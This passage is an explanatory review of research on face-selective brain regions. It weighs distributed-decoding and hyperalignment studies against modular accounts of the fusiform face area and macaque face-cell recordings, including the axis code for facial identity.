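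In another note, the group allowed that the face-preferring region might contain small sites that respond only to faces, interspersed with others that merely prefer them. If so, the region's information about bottles might come entirely from the sites that merely prefer faces, and the face-only sites could still form a module. The group thought electrode recordings from the surface of the human brain gave this arrangement some support. But they added that most face-selective sites in those recordings showed some response to objects, and that even sites that responded only to faces about a fifth of a second after the picture appeared seemed to respond to objects at other times.

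Haxby and his colleagues also could not explain how brain damage can apparently impair face recognition alone. If every part of the ventral temporal cortex carries information about several categories, damage to one part should impair recognition of several categories. They suggested that the damage might cut connections to other areas, or destroy the sites whose responses vary most from one face to another, which need not be the sites that respond most to faces. Their experiment could not test the second idea because it compared responses to different categories, not to individual faces.

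### Matching patterns across people

The 2001 method compared each person's response patterns only with other patterns from the same person. The peak responses to faces and houses fell in similar places in different people, but the finer patterns did not line up well enough to compare. This left open whether the finer patterns followed any general rule or were accidents of each person's brain.

Ten years later, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) introduced hyperalignment, a method for comparing response patterns across people, in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*. Twenty-one people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner. At each moment, a person's response was a list of numbers, one for each of 1,000 voxels, and the researchers treated this list as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Over the film, these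 points traced a path. The researchers rotated each person's path, allowing mirror images as well, until it lay as close as possible to everyone else's.

A made-up example with two people and two voxels each shows what a rotation can do. The numbers are responses relative to each voxel's average, so they can be negative. During a chase scene, Dana's voxels respond at 5 and 0, and Eli's at 3 and 4. During a conversation, Dana's respond at 0 and 5, and Eli's at −4 and 3. Neither of Eli's voxels responds like Dana's first voxel. But adding 0.6 of Eli's first voxel to 0.8 of his second gives 5 for the chase and 0 for the conversation, the same as Dana's first voxel. The rotation also preserves the distance between the responses to the two scenes. Dana's and Eli's voxels therefore distinguish the scenes in the same way, but through different patterns of response.

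The researchers calculated the rotations from one half of the film and tested them on the other half. They took one person's response to an 18-second segment and looked for the closest match among the other people's average responses to that segment and to more than 1,000 other segments. They also used the rotations from the film to identify still pictures of seven kinds of face and object, and of six animal species.

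| Test | Chance | Brains matched by anatomy | Brains matched by hyperalignment | Trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Faces and objects | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, other people's data were as useful for reading someone's brain activity as that person's own data. The fine patterns in different brains therefore draw largely the same distinctions, even where their layout differs. The film did not have to show the same things as the test pictures. When the researchers removed every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, the method identified animals just as well.

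The film's variety mattered. Rotations based on the still pictures of faces and objects identified only 17.6% of film segments, while rotations based on the film identified 65.8% in the same people. Experiments with a few categories, including the 2001 experiment, therefore sample only a small part of what this cortex distinguishes.

The researchers reduced the 1,000 dimensions to 35 with almost no loss of accuracy. None of the leading dimensions matched the FFA, but a combination of them chosen to separate faces from objects picked out its borders in each person. The patterns inside the FFA also distinguished dog faces from monkey faces, and even shoes from chairs, which gives some support to the shaky 2001 result for shoes.

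Haxby took this to mean that category-selective areas are real but account for a small part of the cortex's response. He called them "very real" in *Neural representations of faces, bodies, and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (Haxby, 2017), a talk he gave before a debate with Kanwisher. *Hyperalignment*, a review by Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), reported that the difference between faces and objects accounted for 7% of the variation in the cortex's response to the film, compared with 22% for the largest single dimension and 58% for all 35 dimensions together.

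The 7% figure is weaker evidence against the importance of the face dimension than it seems. Faces are on screen for much of a film, so a signal for their presence can vary less than it does when pictures of faces alternate with pictures of shoes. With still pictures of animals and objects, a closely related dimension, running from people and other mammals to insects and objects, accounted for more than half of the variation. Haxby pointed out that finer distinctions, such as those between pelicans and warblers, depended on dimensions that accounted for much less. If those small dimensions can carry important information, the face dimension could still be important despite its small share of the variation.

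Haxby also argued in the talk that still pictures had biased the whole field. In a study from his laboratory, people watched videos of five kinds of animal performing four kinds of action, such as eating, running and fighting. In the ventral temporal cortex, the similarity between responses depended more on the action than on the animal. He also described scans of monkeys watching films, in which the presence of a face explained only 3 to 5% of the variation in most face patches, and movement explained more than faces did in every patch. The preference for faces was still strong enough to locate the patches from the film alone. But the results suggest that a region found with photographs of faces may also respond to other things that people and animals do.

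In their 2020 review, Haxby and colleagues went further and proposed that the distinctions a population of neurons can make are more fundamental than the preferences of individual neurons. They compared this with language, where different words can express the same meaning, and with artificial neural networks, where training from different starting points produces different units that still group images in similar ways. Hyperalignment alone cannot test this proposal, because a rotation preserves the distances between patterns whether or not the original voxels had clear preferences. The method would work equally well on a brain in which some neurons respond only to faces.

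## What decoding outside the preferred region shows

Haxby's group reported 83% accuracy inside the face-preferring region. Of their results, this was the hardest to reconcile with the view that the region is a face module, because such a module should carry little information about the difference between a shoe and a bottle. Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002), in *How Distributed Is Visual Category Information in Human Occipito-Temporal Cortex?*, repeated the experiment and separately analyzed the kinds of comparison that the 83% figure had combined.

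Spiridon and Kanwisher used nearly the same method, but varied what the two halves of each person's data had in common. If both halves contain the same photographs of shoes, a high correlation may show only that the cortex responds consistently to the particular outlines and patches of light in those photographs. They therefore split the data in three ways, so that the halves contained identical pictures, different views of the same objects, or different objects from the same category. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. The patterns also generalised when the format of the pictures changed.

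Overall accuracy was 96%, the same as in 2001, and leaving out the voxels selective for faces or houses made little difference. Kanwisher's own laboratory had therefore confirmed that information about categories is widespread, and that this information is about categories rather than individual photographs. After that, the disagreement was only about what information the FFA contains.

### Faces against objects, objects against objects

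A region with more voxels usually gives higher accuracy, so Spiridon and Kanwisher compared sets of 30 voxels from each region. With voxels from the FFA, accuracy was 97.9% for distinguishing faces from objects, but only 68.1% for distinguishing one kind of object from another, where guessing gives 50%. With voxels from early visual cortex, which registers edges and contrast at each point in the image, accuracy on the same object comparisons was 66.0%.

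The FFA did only two percentage points better than early visual cortex, which nobody thinks represents shoes as shoes. The FFA may still have information about objects, but this may be no more than the simple image differences that earlier stages pass on to it. When the researchers used every voxel in the FFA, its accuracy at telling objects apart did not differ significantly from chance.

Spiridon and Kanwisher also looked for specialised sets of voxels that a search for clusters would miss, by taking the 30 voxels most selective for each category wherever they lay. The face voxels distinguished faces better than they distinguished anything else, but no other set had this advantage for its own category. They took this as evidence that the cortex processes faces in a specialised way.

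The study had few volunteers, and the researchers warned against treating a null result as proof that information is absent. That warning matters for the two FFA results. The 68.1% accuracy is some way above guessing, but the result for the whole region is compatible with guessing. If the true accuracy is modest and varies from person to person, a small sample could easily produce both.

### How much pooling explains

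In the 2001 experiment, each category's score averaged seven comparisons, one with each of the other categories. For shoes, three of the seven were with faces, houses and scrambled pictures, which all produce distinctive patterns. Suppose a region distinguishes shoes from those three perfectly, but can only guess when the alternative is a cat, a chair, a bottle or a pair of scissors. Its average is

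(3 × 100% + 4 × 50%) ÷ 7 = 71%

This looks respectable for a region that cannot tell shoes from any other everyday object.

Inside the face-preferring region, Haxby's scores for the small objects were 70% for shoes, 77% for chairs and scissors, and 81% for bottles. Pooling could explain the entire shoe result, but it explains the bottle result less easily, because even if the three easy comparisons were perfect, the other four would have had to average 67% to produce the 81% score. Some of that accuracy may have come from distinguishing bottles from cats, which have faces, rather than from other objects.

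The published scores allow a firmer estimate, because the accuracy for each pair of categories counts towards both categories' scores. Decoding from the region was 99% accurate for houses, for instance, so houses and shoes were hardly ever confused, and most of the errors on shoes must come from other pairs. Applying this reasoning to all eight scores puts accuracy among the four small objects between about 50% and 67%. The bottom of that range is unlikely, because it would require accuracy between cats and scrambled pictures to be no better than chance.

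Spiridon and Kanwisher's 68.1% is just above the top of the range, so the two laboratories may have measured much the same modest ability. Haxby's group stressed that the pooled figure was far above chance, while Spiridon and Kanwisher stressed that 68% is far below 98%.

The laboratories also used slightly different regions. Haxby's included any object-selective voxel that responded most to faces, however narrow the margin, while a functional localiser keeps only voxels that reliably respond more to faces. The looser criterion includes more voxels that also respond well to objects. But the later hyperalignment study distinguished shoes from chairs inside the FFA, so the region probably carries some information about objects.

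### Which voxels a classifier uses

Hanson and colleagues trained a neural network on the whole response patterns in Haxby's scans, then looked for a face area by measuring how much each voxel contributed to the network's decisions about each category. Largely the same voxels contributed to all the categories, and no group of voxels contributed to only one. The researchers called the code combinatorial, meaning that the category depends on the combination of responses rather than on activity in one place.

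*Brain Reading Using Full Brain Support Vector Machines for Object Recognition* (Hanson and Halchenko, 2008) extended the approach to about 40,000 voxels from across the brain in each of ten people. The classifiers distinguished faces from houses with a median accuracy of 97.4% on scans left out of training. Neither the FFA nor the parahippocampal place area was uniquely informative about its preferred category.

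The paper's subtitle denies that the brain has an area for identifying faces. That goes well beyond the evidence, because a voxel's importance to a classifier is a poor guide to what the voxel responds to. Suppose voxel A responds one unit above its usual level to a face and one unit below it to a house, but interference in the scanner adds or subtracts three units. Its readings are 4 or −2 for faces and 2 or −4 for houses, so the two ranges overlap. Voxel B picks up only the interference, so it reads 3 or −3 whichever picture is shown. Subtracting B from A gives +1 for every face and −1 for every house. A classifier will therefore learn to rely on B as heavily as on A, and disturbing B will ruin the classifier's performance, although B does not respond to faces.

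A region can also look dispensable in a decoding analysis even though the brain depends on it. When many voxels carry the same signal, a classifier can do without any one of them. And when the only choice is between faces and houses, a voxel that responds to houses is as useful as one that responds to faces. These analyses show that a classifier can detect faces without the FFA, but they don't test whether the brain can.

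### Why faces stand out

O'Toole, Jiang and colleagues (2005), in *Partially Distributed Representations of Objects and Faces in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, compared the mistakes of two classifiers that used the same algorithm. They trained one to use a map of a person's brain activity to name the category the person was viewing, and the other to name the category from a description of the picture's visual appearance. The two classifiers tended to confuse the same pairs of categories, even when the pictures showed objects from several angles or contained little more than fine outlines.

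Categories that look alike therefore seem to share more of their pattern in the cortex than categories that look different. This position is more moderate than either side's in 2001, since it allows two categories to overlap a lot or a little. It also gives faces no special status beyond their appearance. Haxby co-wrote both this study and the 2004 neural-network study, so neither is an independent check on his own experiment.

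If appearance shapes the patterns, faces may score well because they look very similar to one another and very different from everything else. The computer model built by Cowell and Cottrell, which reproduced both laboratories' results, illustrates this explanation. It reduces each picture to 20 numbers that summarise its edges at different scales and orientations, and passes them to a square grid of between 1,600 and 4,900 units that represents object-processing cortex. The unit whose connections best match the numbers adjusts its connections to match them more closely, and its neighbours do the same to a lesser degree. This learning rule is the same for faces as for other objects. After many pictures, neighbouring units respond to similar pictures, and units that prefer the same category tend to form clusters.

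Cowell and Cottrell trained 100 of these networks on six of Haxby's categories. Accuracy was 85% with all the object-selective units and the same without those that responded most to either category being compared. The researchers then took the 30 units most selective for each category, as Spiridon and Kanwisher had done with voxels.

| Category to distinguish | Accuracy in the 30 face units | Accuracy in the 30 units for that category |
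|---|---|---|
| Faces | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Houses | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| Chairs | 79.0% | 76.5% |
| Bottles | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| Scissors | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Shoes | 69.3% | 69.3% |

The face units were most accurate on faces, but no other set was most accurate on its own category. The 30 shoe units, for instance, distinguished bottles with 85.0% accuracy but shoes with only 69.3%. The difference came from the pictures. Photographs of different faces activated much the same units, and shoes and scissors barely activated those units. Different pairs of scissors produced widely varying patterns.

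Spiridon and Kanwisher's result therefore does not require a mechanism built specially for faces, but it is not evidence against one either, as Cowell and Cottrell acknowledged. The trained grid also contains a cluster of units that respond mainly to faces. The model explains how ordinary learning could produce such a cluster, which is more relevant to how a face area develops than to what it does.

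The model also matches the direction of the brain's effect but not its size. Accuracy for faces was about 10 points above the average for other categories in the model's face units, and about 30 points above it in the FFA. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Cowell and Cottrell changed the scoring. The model has no noise and would have got nearly everything right under the original method, so they used a rule that converts differences between correlations into probabilities. Still, the larger gap in the brain may reflect something beyond the similarity of the photographs. The model also did not reproduce the brain's surplus of voxels selective for faces and houses.

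### Telling one face from another

A region that recognises faces should respond differently to different people, as well as separate faces from shoes. Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007), in *Individual faces elicit distinct response patterns in human anterior temporal cortex*, looked for such differences by repeatedly showing eleven people the same four pictures: a man's face, a woman's face and two houses. Using so few pictures let them measure the response to each one precisely, but they tested only one pair of faces. They matched the faces in size, view and lighting. To keep the volunteers attentive, they mixed in slightly distorted versions of the pictures for them to spot.

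The researchers used half of each person's data to choose and weight the voxels, and the other half to test whether the weighted response differed between the two faces. They found no difference in the FFA, even when they expanded the region step by step from 10 voxels to 4,000 or searched its surroundings for the most informative voxels. The response in the front of the right temporal lobe did differ once the analysis included more than about 200 voxels.

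Simple image differences are unlikely to explain this, because early visual cortex distinguished every pair of pictures except the two faces. But the experiment used one photograph of each person, and the two people differed in sex, so the region may not have been responding to identity itself.

The part of the temporal lobe with the clearest information about which face was present did not respond significantly more to faces than to houses. A search for strong average responses would have missed it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggested that the FFA detects a face and then engages the front of the temporal lobe to identify it.

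They did not conclude that the FFA lacks information about individuals. Earlier adaptation experiments, such as Yovel and Kanwisher's, had found a larger FFA signal when the face changed than when it repeated. If the neurons that prefer one face are evenly mixed with those that prefer another, each voxel will respond equally to both faces, and adaptation may detect a difference that voxel patterns do not show. But adaptation can also mislead, because a new face may attract attention and raise the signal in many areas, including some that do not distinguish the faces.

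Nestor, Plaut and Behrmann (2011), in *Unraveling the distributed neural code of facial identity through spatiotemporal pattern analysis*, ran a harder test and got a positive result. They showed eight people the faces of four men, each with four expressions, and asked them to identify each man regardless of expression. The researchers gave all four faces the same hair and matched them for age and average brightness, but chose men whose faces otherwise differed as much as possible. They also analysed how the response developed over three successive scans.

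The right FFA distinguished the men better than chance, and so did the left FFA after the researchers discarded its least useful measurements, but early visual cortex did not. A wider search found four other informative regions, three in the fusiform gyrus and one near the front of the right temporal lobe, and none was reliably selective for faces.

The right FFA also distinguished four invented words, such as "plang" and "greld", across different fonts, which fits the individuation hypothesis better than a region devoted to faces. Spiridon and Kanwisher had found little information about non-preferred stimuli in the FFA. This result does not directly contradict them, because telling similar words apart is a trained, fine discrimination, unlike telling a shoe from a bottle. But only one of the other four informative regions distinguished the words, so the network as a whole does not look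 like general machinery for telling similar things apart.

Later work has supported the positive result. Tsantani and colleagues (2021) list several studies that distinguished individual faces from patterns in the FFA and in other face-selective regions. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Collins, Koski and Olson, 2016) reports information about both facial identity and conceptual attributes of people in the temporal lobe's anterior face area. The failure to find identity in the FFA in 2007 therefore looks like a limit of the method, and Spiridon and Kanwisher's null result for objects should be read with the same caution.

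### Information that nothing reads

Even a clear positive result may reflect information that the brain never uses, and many weak responses together can carry a lot of this information. Suppose one unit's average response to faces is four standard deviations above its average response to objects, where the standard deviation measures how much a response varies from one presentation to the next. A threshold halfway between the two averages classifies 97.7% of pictures correctly. Suppose also that each of a hundred other units responds only 0.2 standard deviations more to faces than to objects. A threshold on any one of them classifies just 54.0% of pictures correctly.

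Summing the hundred weak responses gives a difference between the averages of 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the units vary independently, their fluctuations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of units, to √100 = 10. The averages are then 20 ÷ 10 = 2 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them is one standard deviation from each, so 84.1% of each bell curve falls on the correct side.

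An experimenter who removes the strong unit and decodes from the others will therefore report 84% accuracy and correctly conclude that information about faces is widely distributed. But if the next stage of the brain receives input only from the strong unit, the classifier is using information that this stage never receives. The same problem arises with probes, the classifiers that researchers train on the internal activity of language models.

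| Units that the reader uses | Separation in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One weak unit | 0.2 | 54.0% |
| 100 weak units, independent noise | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| 100 weak units, correlated noise | 0.6 | 61.9% |
| The strong unit | 4.0 | 97.7% |
| The strong unit and 100 weak units, independent noise | 4.5 | 98.7% |

The last row contains the best abstract argument for Haxby's side. A reader that combined all 101 units would reduce its error rate from 2.3% to 1.3%. Connections that nearly halve the number of mistakes are useful, so evolution or learning might well have produced them.

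The argument depends on the noise being independent. In the third row, the noise in every pair of weak units has a correlation of 0.1, so some of their fluctuations no longer cancel. The reader's accuracy never rises above about 62%, however many weak units it adds. Adding them to the strong unit improves accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) recorded from electrodes inside the skull, across the temporal cortex of eight people. A model that focused on the face-selective sites distinguished faces from other pictures at least as well as models that used more widely spread sites. This suggests that weakly responding sites may add little to detecting a face. However, electrodes sample only a small part of the cortex, and the result does not extend to recognising individuals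 or telling shoes from bottles.

### Does decoding reveal a representation?

The philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) turn this worry into a general objection in *Decoding the Brain*. They object to the assumption, which they call the "decoder's dictum", that information decoded from a pattern of activity is strong evidence of what the pattern represents. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

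The dictum has a more serious defence than its critics sometimes allow. The retina already contains all the information a person can see, so the task of vision is to put that information into a format that later stages can use. A single neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs, as do the linear classifiers that most laboratories use. If such a classifier can separate faces from shoes, a neuron with the right connections could too, so the information is in a usable format. On this view, researchers should distrust only more powerful classifiers, which might extract information that no single neuron could.

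Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also too good at finding differences. Their main example is early visual cortex, because physiologists know a good deal about how it represents edge orientation. Researchers can decode orientation from it with fMRI, but the voxels are too large to resolve the fine columns of neurons that represent orientation. The classifier may instead exploit uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in the map of the visual field, or the response to the edges of the stimulus. So even when the brain represents what researchers decode, the classifier may be relying on something else.

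Higher decoding accuracy does not reliably show which area specializes in processing the information. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex but only 65% from the area best known for processing motion. Nor does low accuracy reliably show that an area lacks the information. They cite work on monkeys by Dubois and colleagues, in which the identity of a face could not be decoded from fMRI patterns in areas where single-neuron recordings showed a strong signal for it.

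A classifier can succeed even when it is based on the wrong theory of the code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulated system that represents numbers in binary, so that five is 101. The researchers could decode its activity using the numbers' decimal features because each binary number corresponds to one decimal number. Someone who took this as evidence of the format would have wrongly concluded that the system represented numbers in decimal.

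Interpreting the FFA's information about objects may involve a similar confusion. A pure face detector, whose output rises with a picture's resemblance to a face, might respond at 3 to the front of a car, 2 to a handbag and 1 to a pair of scissors. An experimenter could identify the object from that output, although the detector represents only how much each object resembles a face. Schrouff and colleagues found a gradient of this kind, with face-selective sites responding progressively more to the faces of marine animals, birds, mammals and humans.

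Face pareidolia means seeing a face in an object. In electrode recordings from the human brain, *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025) found that 89% of the sites selective for face-like objects overlapped with face-selective regions. The strength of a site's response to real faces also predicted its response to face-like objects almost as well as the noise in the data allowed. Some responses to non-faces in these regions are therefore part of a signal about faces. This explanation works less well for the invented words in Nestor and colleagues' experiment, because those words do not look like faces.

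The best reply to Ritchie and colleagues is to give up the dictum and use decoding alongside other evidence. Spiridon and Kanwisher's tests with new views and new objects rule out a classifier that relies on incidental features of particular photographs. Hyperalignment makes it unlikely that the patterns are peculiar to one brain. Neither finding shows that later stages use the patterns, but both narrow down what the information could be. Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding can contribute to such a case.

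A link to behaviour strengthens the case further. If people use a pattern to make a decision, it should be clearer when they decide correctly. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which people had to distinguish shapes. Researchers could decode the shape's category from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. In the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds to object shape, they could decode it only on correct trials.

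Even this doesn't show that the brain uses the information. A region can carry a copy of information that the brain uses from somewhere else, and the copy will be clear whenever the original is. For example, activity in primary visual cortex can predict whether a person experiences a visual illusion, but the person's decision may depend on later areas that transform the information into another format. To test whether the brain uses a shoe's weak pattern in the FFA, an experimenter would disrupt that pattern without affecting the rest of the cortex, then check whether the person still recognised the shoe.

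## Recordings from single neurons in face patches

A brain scan cannot show whether the FFA's weak response to a shoe comes from all of its neurons or only some of them. Suppose a region responds at 30 to faces and at 10 to objects. Every cell in it might respond at those levels, or two-thirds of the cells might respond at 45 to faces and ignore objects, while the other third respond at 30 to objects and ignore faces. A voxel would register 30 and 10 either way. The face cells could form a pure module only in the second case, where unrelated neighbours would produce the response to objects.

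An electrode can distinguish these arrangements because it records the spikes of individual cells and times them to the millisecond. But it samples only the few cells near its tip, and for decades physiologists had no map of where to put it. They found clusters of face-selective cells scattered through the macaque temporal lobe, but these cells made up no more than 20 to 30% of the total in any region they recorded from. Either no region consisted mainly of face cells, or the electrodes had missed one that did.

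### How pure is a face patch?

In 2006 Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues used fMRI scans of two macaques to guide their electrodes. Macaques have six face patches in each hemisphere, according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*. Tsao's group chose to record from the largest, the middle face patch, which covers about 16 square millimetres and may be the counterpart of the human FFA. Scanning each animal mattered because the patch's position varied, from the lip of a groove in one monkey to the bottom of the groove in the other.

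The monkeys saw 96 pictures, 16 each of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. The researchers recorded from all 405 cells they came across, and more than three-quarters responded to at least one picture. They calculated the preference index introduced earlier for each responsive cell, with all the non-face pictures in place of houses, and counted the cell as face-selective if the index was above 0.33 or below −0.33 (the two-to-one rule).

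By that measure, 97% of the visually responsive cells (302 of 310) were face-selective. This includes some cells that faces inhibited, and counting only those that faces excited lowers the figure to 90%. The size of the index averaged 0.90 in one monkey and 0.87 in the other, so a typical cell's responses to faces and objects differed by a factor of 19 in the first monkey and 14 in the second. In fMRI, the human FFA responds about 3 times as strongly to faces as to objects. Blurring in the scanner may explain part of that gap, but the comparison is across species as well as methods.

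The few objects that activated the cells were round, including a clock and an apple. Tsao's group took this as a sign that the patch recognises faces by analysing their visual shape.

The cells also carried information about individual faces. The combined activity of 94 cells during a single presentation was used to identify which of the 96 pictures the monkey was looking at. For faces, the identification was correct 74% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Most cells responded to many different faces, so identity depended on the combination of responses, as in the earlier example with Anna, Ben and Carla.

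Later counts have mostly been below 97%. Aparicio, Issa and DiCarlo (2016), in *Neurophysiological Organization of the Middle Face Patch in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, list figures of 82 to 94% from follow-up studies by Tsao, Freiwald and their colleagues. Another laboratory found only about 42%, but estimated that it had recorded from the margins of the patch.

Electrodes have to travel 20 to 30 millimetres through the brain to reach the patch, so a small error in angle can make them miss it. To find out whether location explained the disagreement, Aparicio and colleagues used x-rays to locate the electrode at hundreds of sites in two monkeys. Most recordings picked up several neurons at once. Near the centre of the patch, up to 93% of sites responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects, and the share fell gradually with distance. Extremely selective sites were about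 40 times more common inside the patch than outside it. But even neighbouring sites could differ a lot in how selectively they responded to faces.

The 97% figure therefore describes the core of a patch fairly well, but not the whole area that a scanner marks out. The patch has no sharp border, which fits a peak in a continuous map better than a sealed compartment. At the core, however, cells that prefer objects are too rare to account for much of the response to objects, so that response must come mainly from the face cells. If the human FFA has the same structure, the dispute about weak responses is about how face cells respond to images without faces.

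### The axis code

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, proposed a simple rule for how a face-selective cell's response varies from one face to another. They described each face by a list of 50 numbers, which makes it a point in a 50-dimensional vector space (Simons Foundation, *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code*, 2017). Twenty-five of the numbers describe shape, such as the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The other 25 describe appearance, meaning the texture and shading that remain once shape is removed.

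She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write the rule as

r = **c** · **f** + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, **f** is the list of the face's features, **c** is the cell's list of weights, and c₀ is a constant. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The weights define a direction in face space, called the cell's preferred axis. The difference between the response and c₀ is proportional to the face's projection onto that axis, which is how far along the axis the face lies.

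In an invented example with two dimensions, the features are eye spacing and skin brightness, each measured from the average face. Two cells each have a c₀ of 10. Cell 1 has weights of 2 for eye spacing and 1 for skin brightness, and cell 2 has weights of 1 and −2.

| | Eye spacing | Skin brightness | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average face | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Face P | 2 | −1 | 13 | 14 |
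| Face Q | 1 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Face R | 0 | 3 | 13 | 4 |

Cell 1 responds equally to faces P, Q and R, although P has widely spaced eyes and slightly dark skin while R has average eyes and very bright skin. The three faces lie on a line perpendicular to the cell's axis, and moving along that line does not change the cell's response. With 50 dimensions, a face can change in 49 directions perpendicular to the axis without affecting the response. *Simple and complex cells revisited* calls this flat tuning.

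Chang and Tsao tested the prediction by constructing faces that looked very different but had the same projection onto a cell's axis. The cell responded identically to them, which would not happen if it were selective for a particular person.

Cell 2 does distinguish the three faces, and the two cells together specify each face completely. If cell 1 fires at 13 and cell 2 at 9, then twice the eye spacing plus the brightness is 3, and the eye spacing minus twice the brightness is −1. The only solution is an eye spacing of 1 and a brightness of 1, which is face Q. Fifty dimensions would require at least 50 cells with different axes, and more in practice because neurons are noisy.

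Chang and Tsao recorded from 205 cells, 106 in one patch and 99 in another, according to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*. They used the responses to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen, and Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* reported that the reconstructions looked almost exactly like the original pictures. The cells responded to the same features when the faces turned to profile.

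Press coverage said the study had cracked the brain's code for faces. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary with the same title as the paper, objected that physiologists had long proposed population codes for individual faces, and called the rival idea of one neuron per face a straw man. Their complaint about novelty is fair, but the earlier proposals included no formula for predicting how strongly a given cell will fire in response to a new face.

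The formula also has limits. Early tests used only unfamiliar faces, and a later study by She and colleagues found that familiarity changes the code. A cell's axis can mix many features, so it may not correspond to anything with a name. Reconstruction, like any decoding, doesn't show whether the rest of the monkey's brain uses the code.

### Axes for objects

Chang and Tsao mapped the axes using faces, as most studies of face cells had done. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) analysed responses to hundreds of non-face objects, recorded in and around macaque face patches. Each cell's responses were graded, stronger to some objects than to others, and the researchers could predict from these responses alone how strongly the cell preferred faces.

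The axis code could explain this result if the space contains all objects, not just faces. In the invented example below, each picture has a position in a two-dimensional object space, and faces lie far out in one corner. Both cells have a constant of 10. Cell A has weights of 1 and 1, and cell B has weights of 1 and −1.

| | Position | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | (2, 1) | 13 | 11 |
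| Apple | (1, 1) | 12 | 10 |
| Shoe | (−1, −2) | 7 | 11 |
| Typical face | (6, 6) | 22 | 10 |

Each cell's responses to the clock, apple and shoe are enough to calculate its weights, and those weights determine its response to a face. Cell A responds to faces about twice as strongly as to the average object, so it counts as a face cell. But it follows the same rule as cell B and differs only in that its axis happens to point towards the corner where faces lie.

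On this domain-general view, "face cell" is only a label for cells whose axes point in a certain direction. Artificial networks trained to classify all kinds of objects support this view, because their internal features predict the responses of face cells well. The inferotemporal cortex also appears to contain a map of object space, with face patches occupying one quadrant. This is close to Haxby's idea of a map of visual form.

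Vinken and colleagues found that colour and simple shape properties, such as roundness, did not explain the link between object and face responses. Roundness, as in the clock and the apple in the 2006 study, therefore only partly explains the weak responses to objects. The link shows that these responses are systematic, so they are hard to dismiss as noise. It does not show that a monkey uses them to recognise objects, because a pure face detector would also respond to objects in a graded way.

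### What drives a face cell

If face cells are tuned to visual features, some images that are not faces should drive them as strongly as faces do. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) searched for such images with an algorithm called XDream. A generative network produces a set of images, the researchers record how strongly a neuron responds to each, and the algorithm uses those responses to choose the next set. Over many rounds, the images evolve to drive the neuron more strongly, without the researchers having to assume in advance which features it responds to.

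The main analysis covered 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that preferred other things. Face neurons had to respond at least three times as strongly to faces as to objects. The evolved images activated the face neurons as effectively as photographs of faces did. One neuron in the middle face patch fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and 64 for its evolved images.

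Human volunteers rarely described these images as faces. When asked for one word per image, their most common answer for the images from face neurons was "monkey", at 14%, and only 4% of answers were "face". For the images from other neurons, 3% of answers were "monkey" and 2% were "face". Volunteers readily recognised real faces that the researchers had redrawn in the generator's style, so the style did not explain the result. The researchers concluded that face neurons respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, and not to the category itself.

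This argument is strong against the idea that a face neuron represents the concept of a face, but weaker against the idea that the neuron's function is to detect faces. Any detector built from visual features will respond wrongly to some inputs, and a search that optimises the neuron's response is well suited to finding them. The axis code predicts such images, because a response that keeps rising along an axis will be higher for an exaggerated combination of features than for any real face. The images optimised for face neurons were also more face-like than those optimised for other neurons.

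Similar evidence comes from rearranged faces. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the earliest stage known to contain face cells, neurons respond mainly to features around the eyes. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals* reports a screen of 82 images with facial parts in varied positions. Twenty-one of these arrangements drove the population to more than 90% of its response to a normal face. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* attributes even the responses of cells further forward, which distinguish individuals better, to local features.

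The responses of face cells differ from perception even more clearly for illusory faces. People see a face in an electrical socket because of how its parts are arranged. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, found that macaque face cells also respond selectively to such pictures, but that the parts that serve as "eyes" drive the response, even without the face-like arrangement. The responses also did not match people's ratings of how face-like the pictures were.

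Human recordings also suggest a looser link. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, only 21.5% of the electrode contacts selective for human faces were also selective for face-like objects. However, each contact combines signals from many neurons, and comparing monkey cells with human judgments assumes that monkeys see the same illusions.

In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) found that face cells respond to the part of a picture where the context suggests a face should be, such as above a body, even if something else is there. In two monkeys, cells in the middle face patch responded more to a covered face than to parts of the picture where no face belonged, though less than to a visible face.

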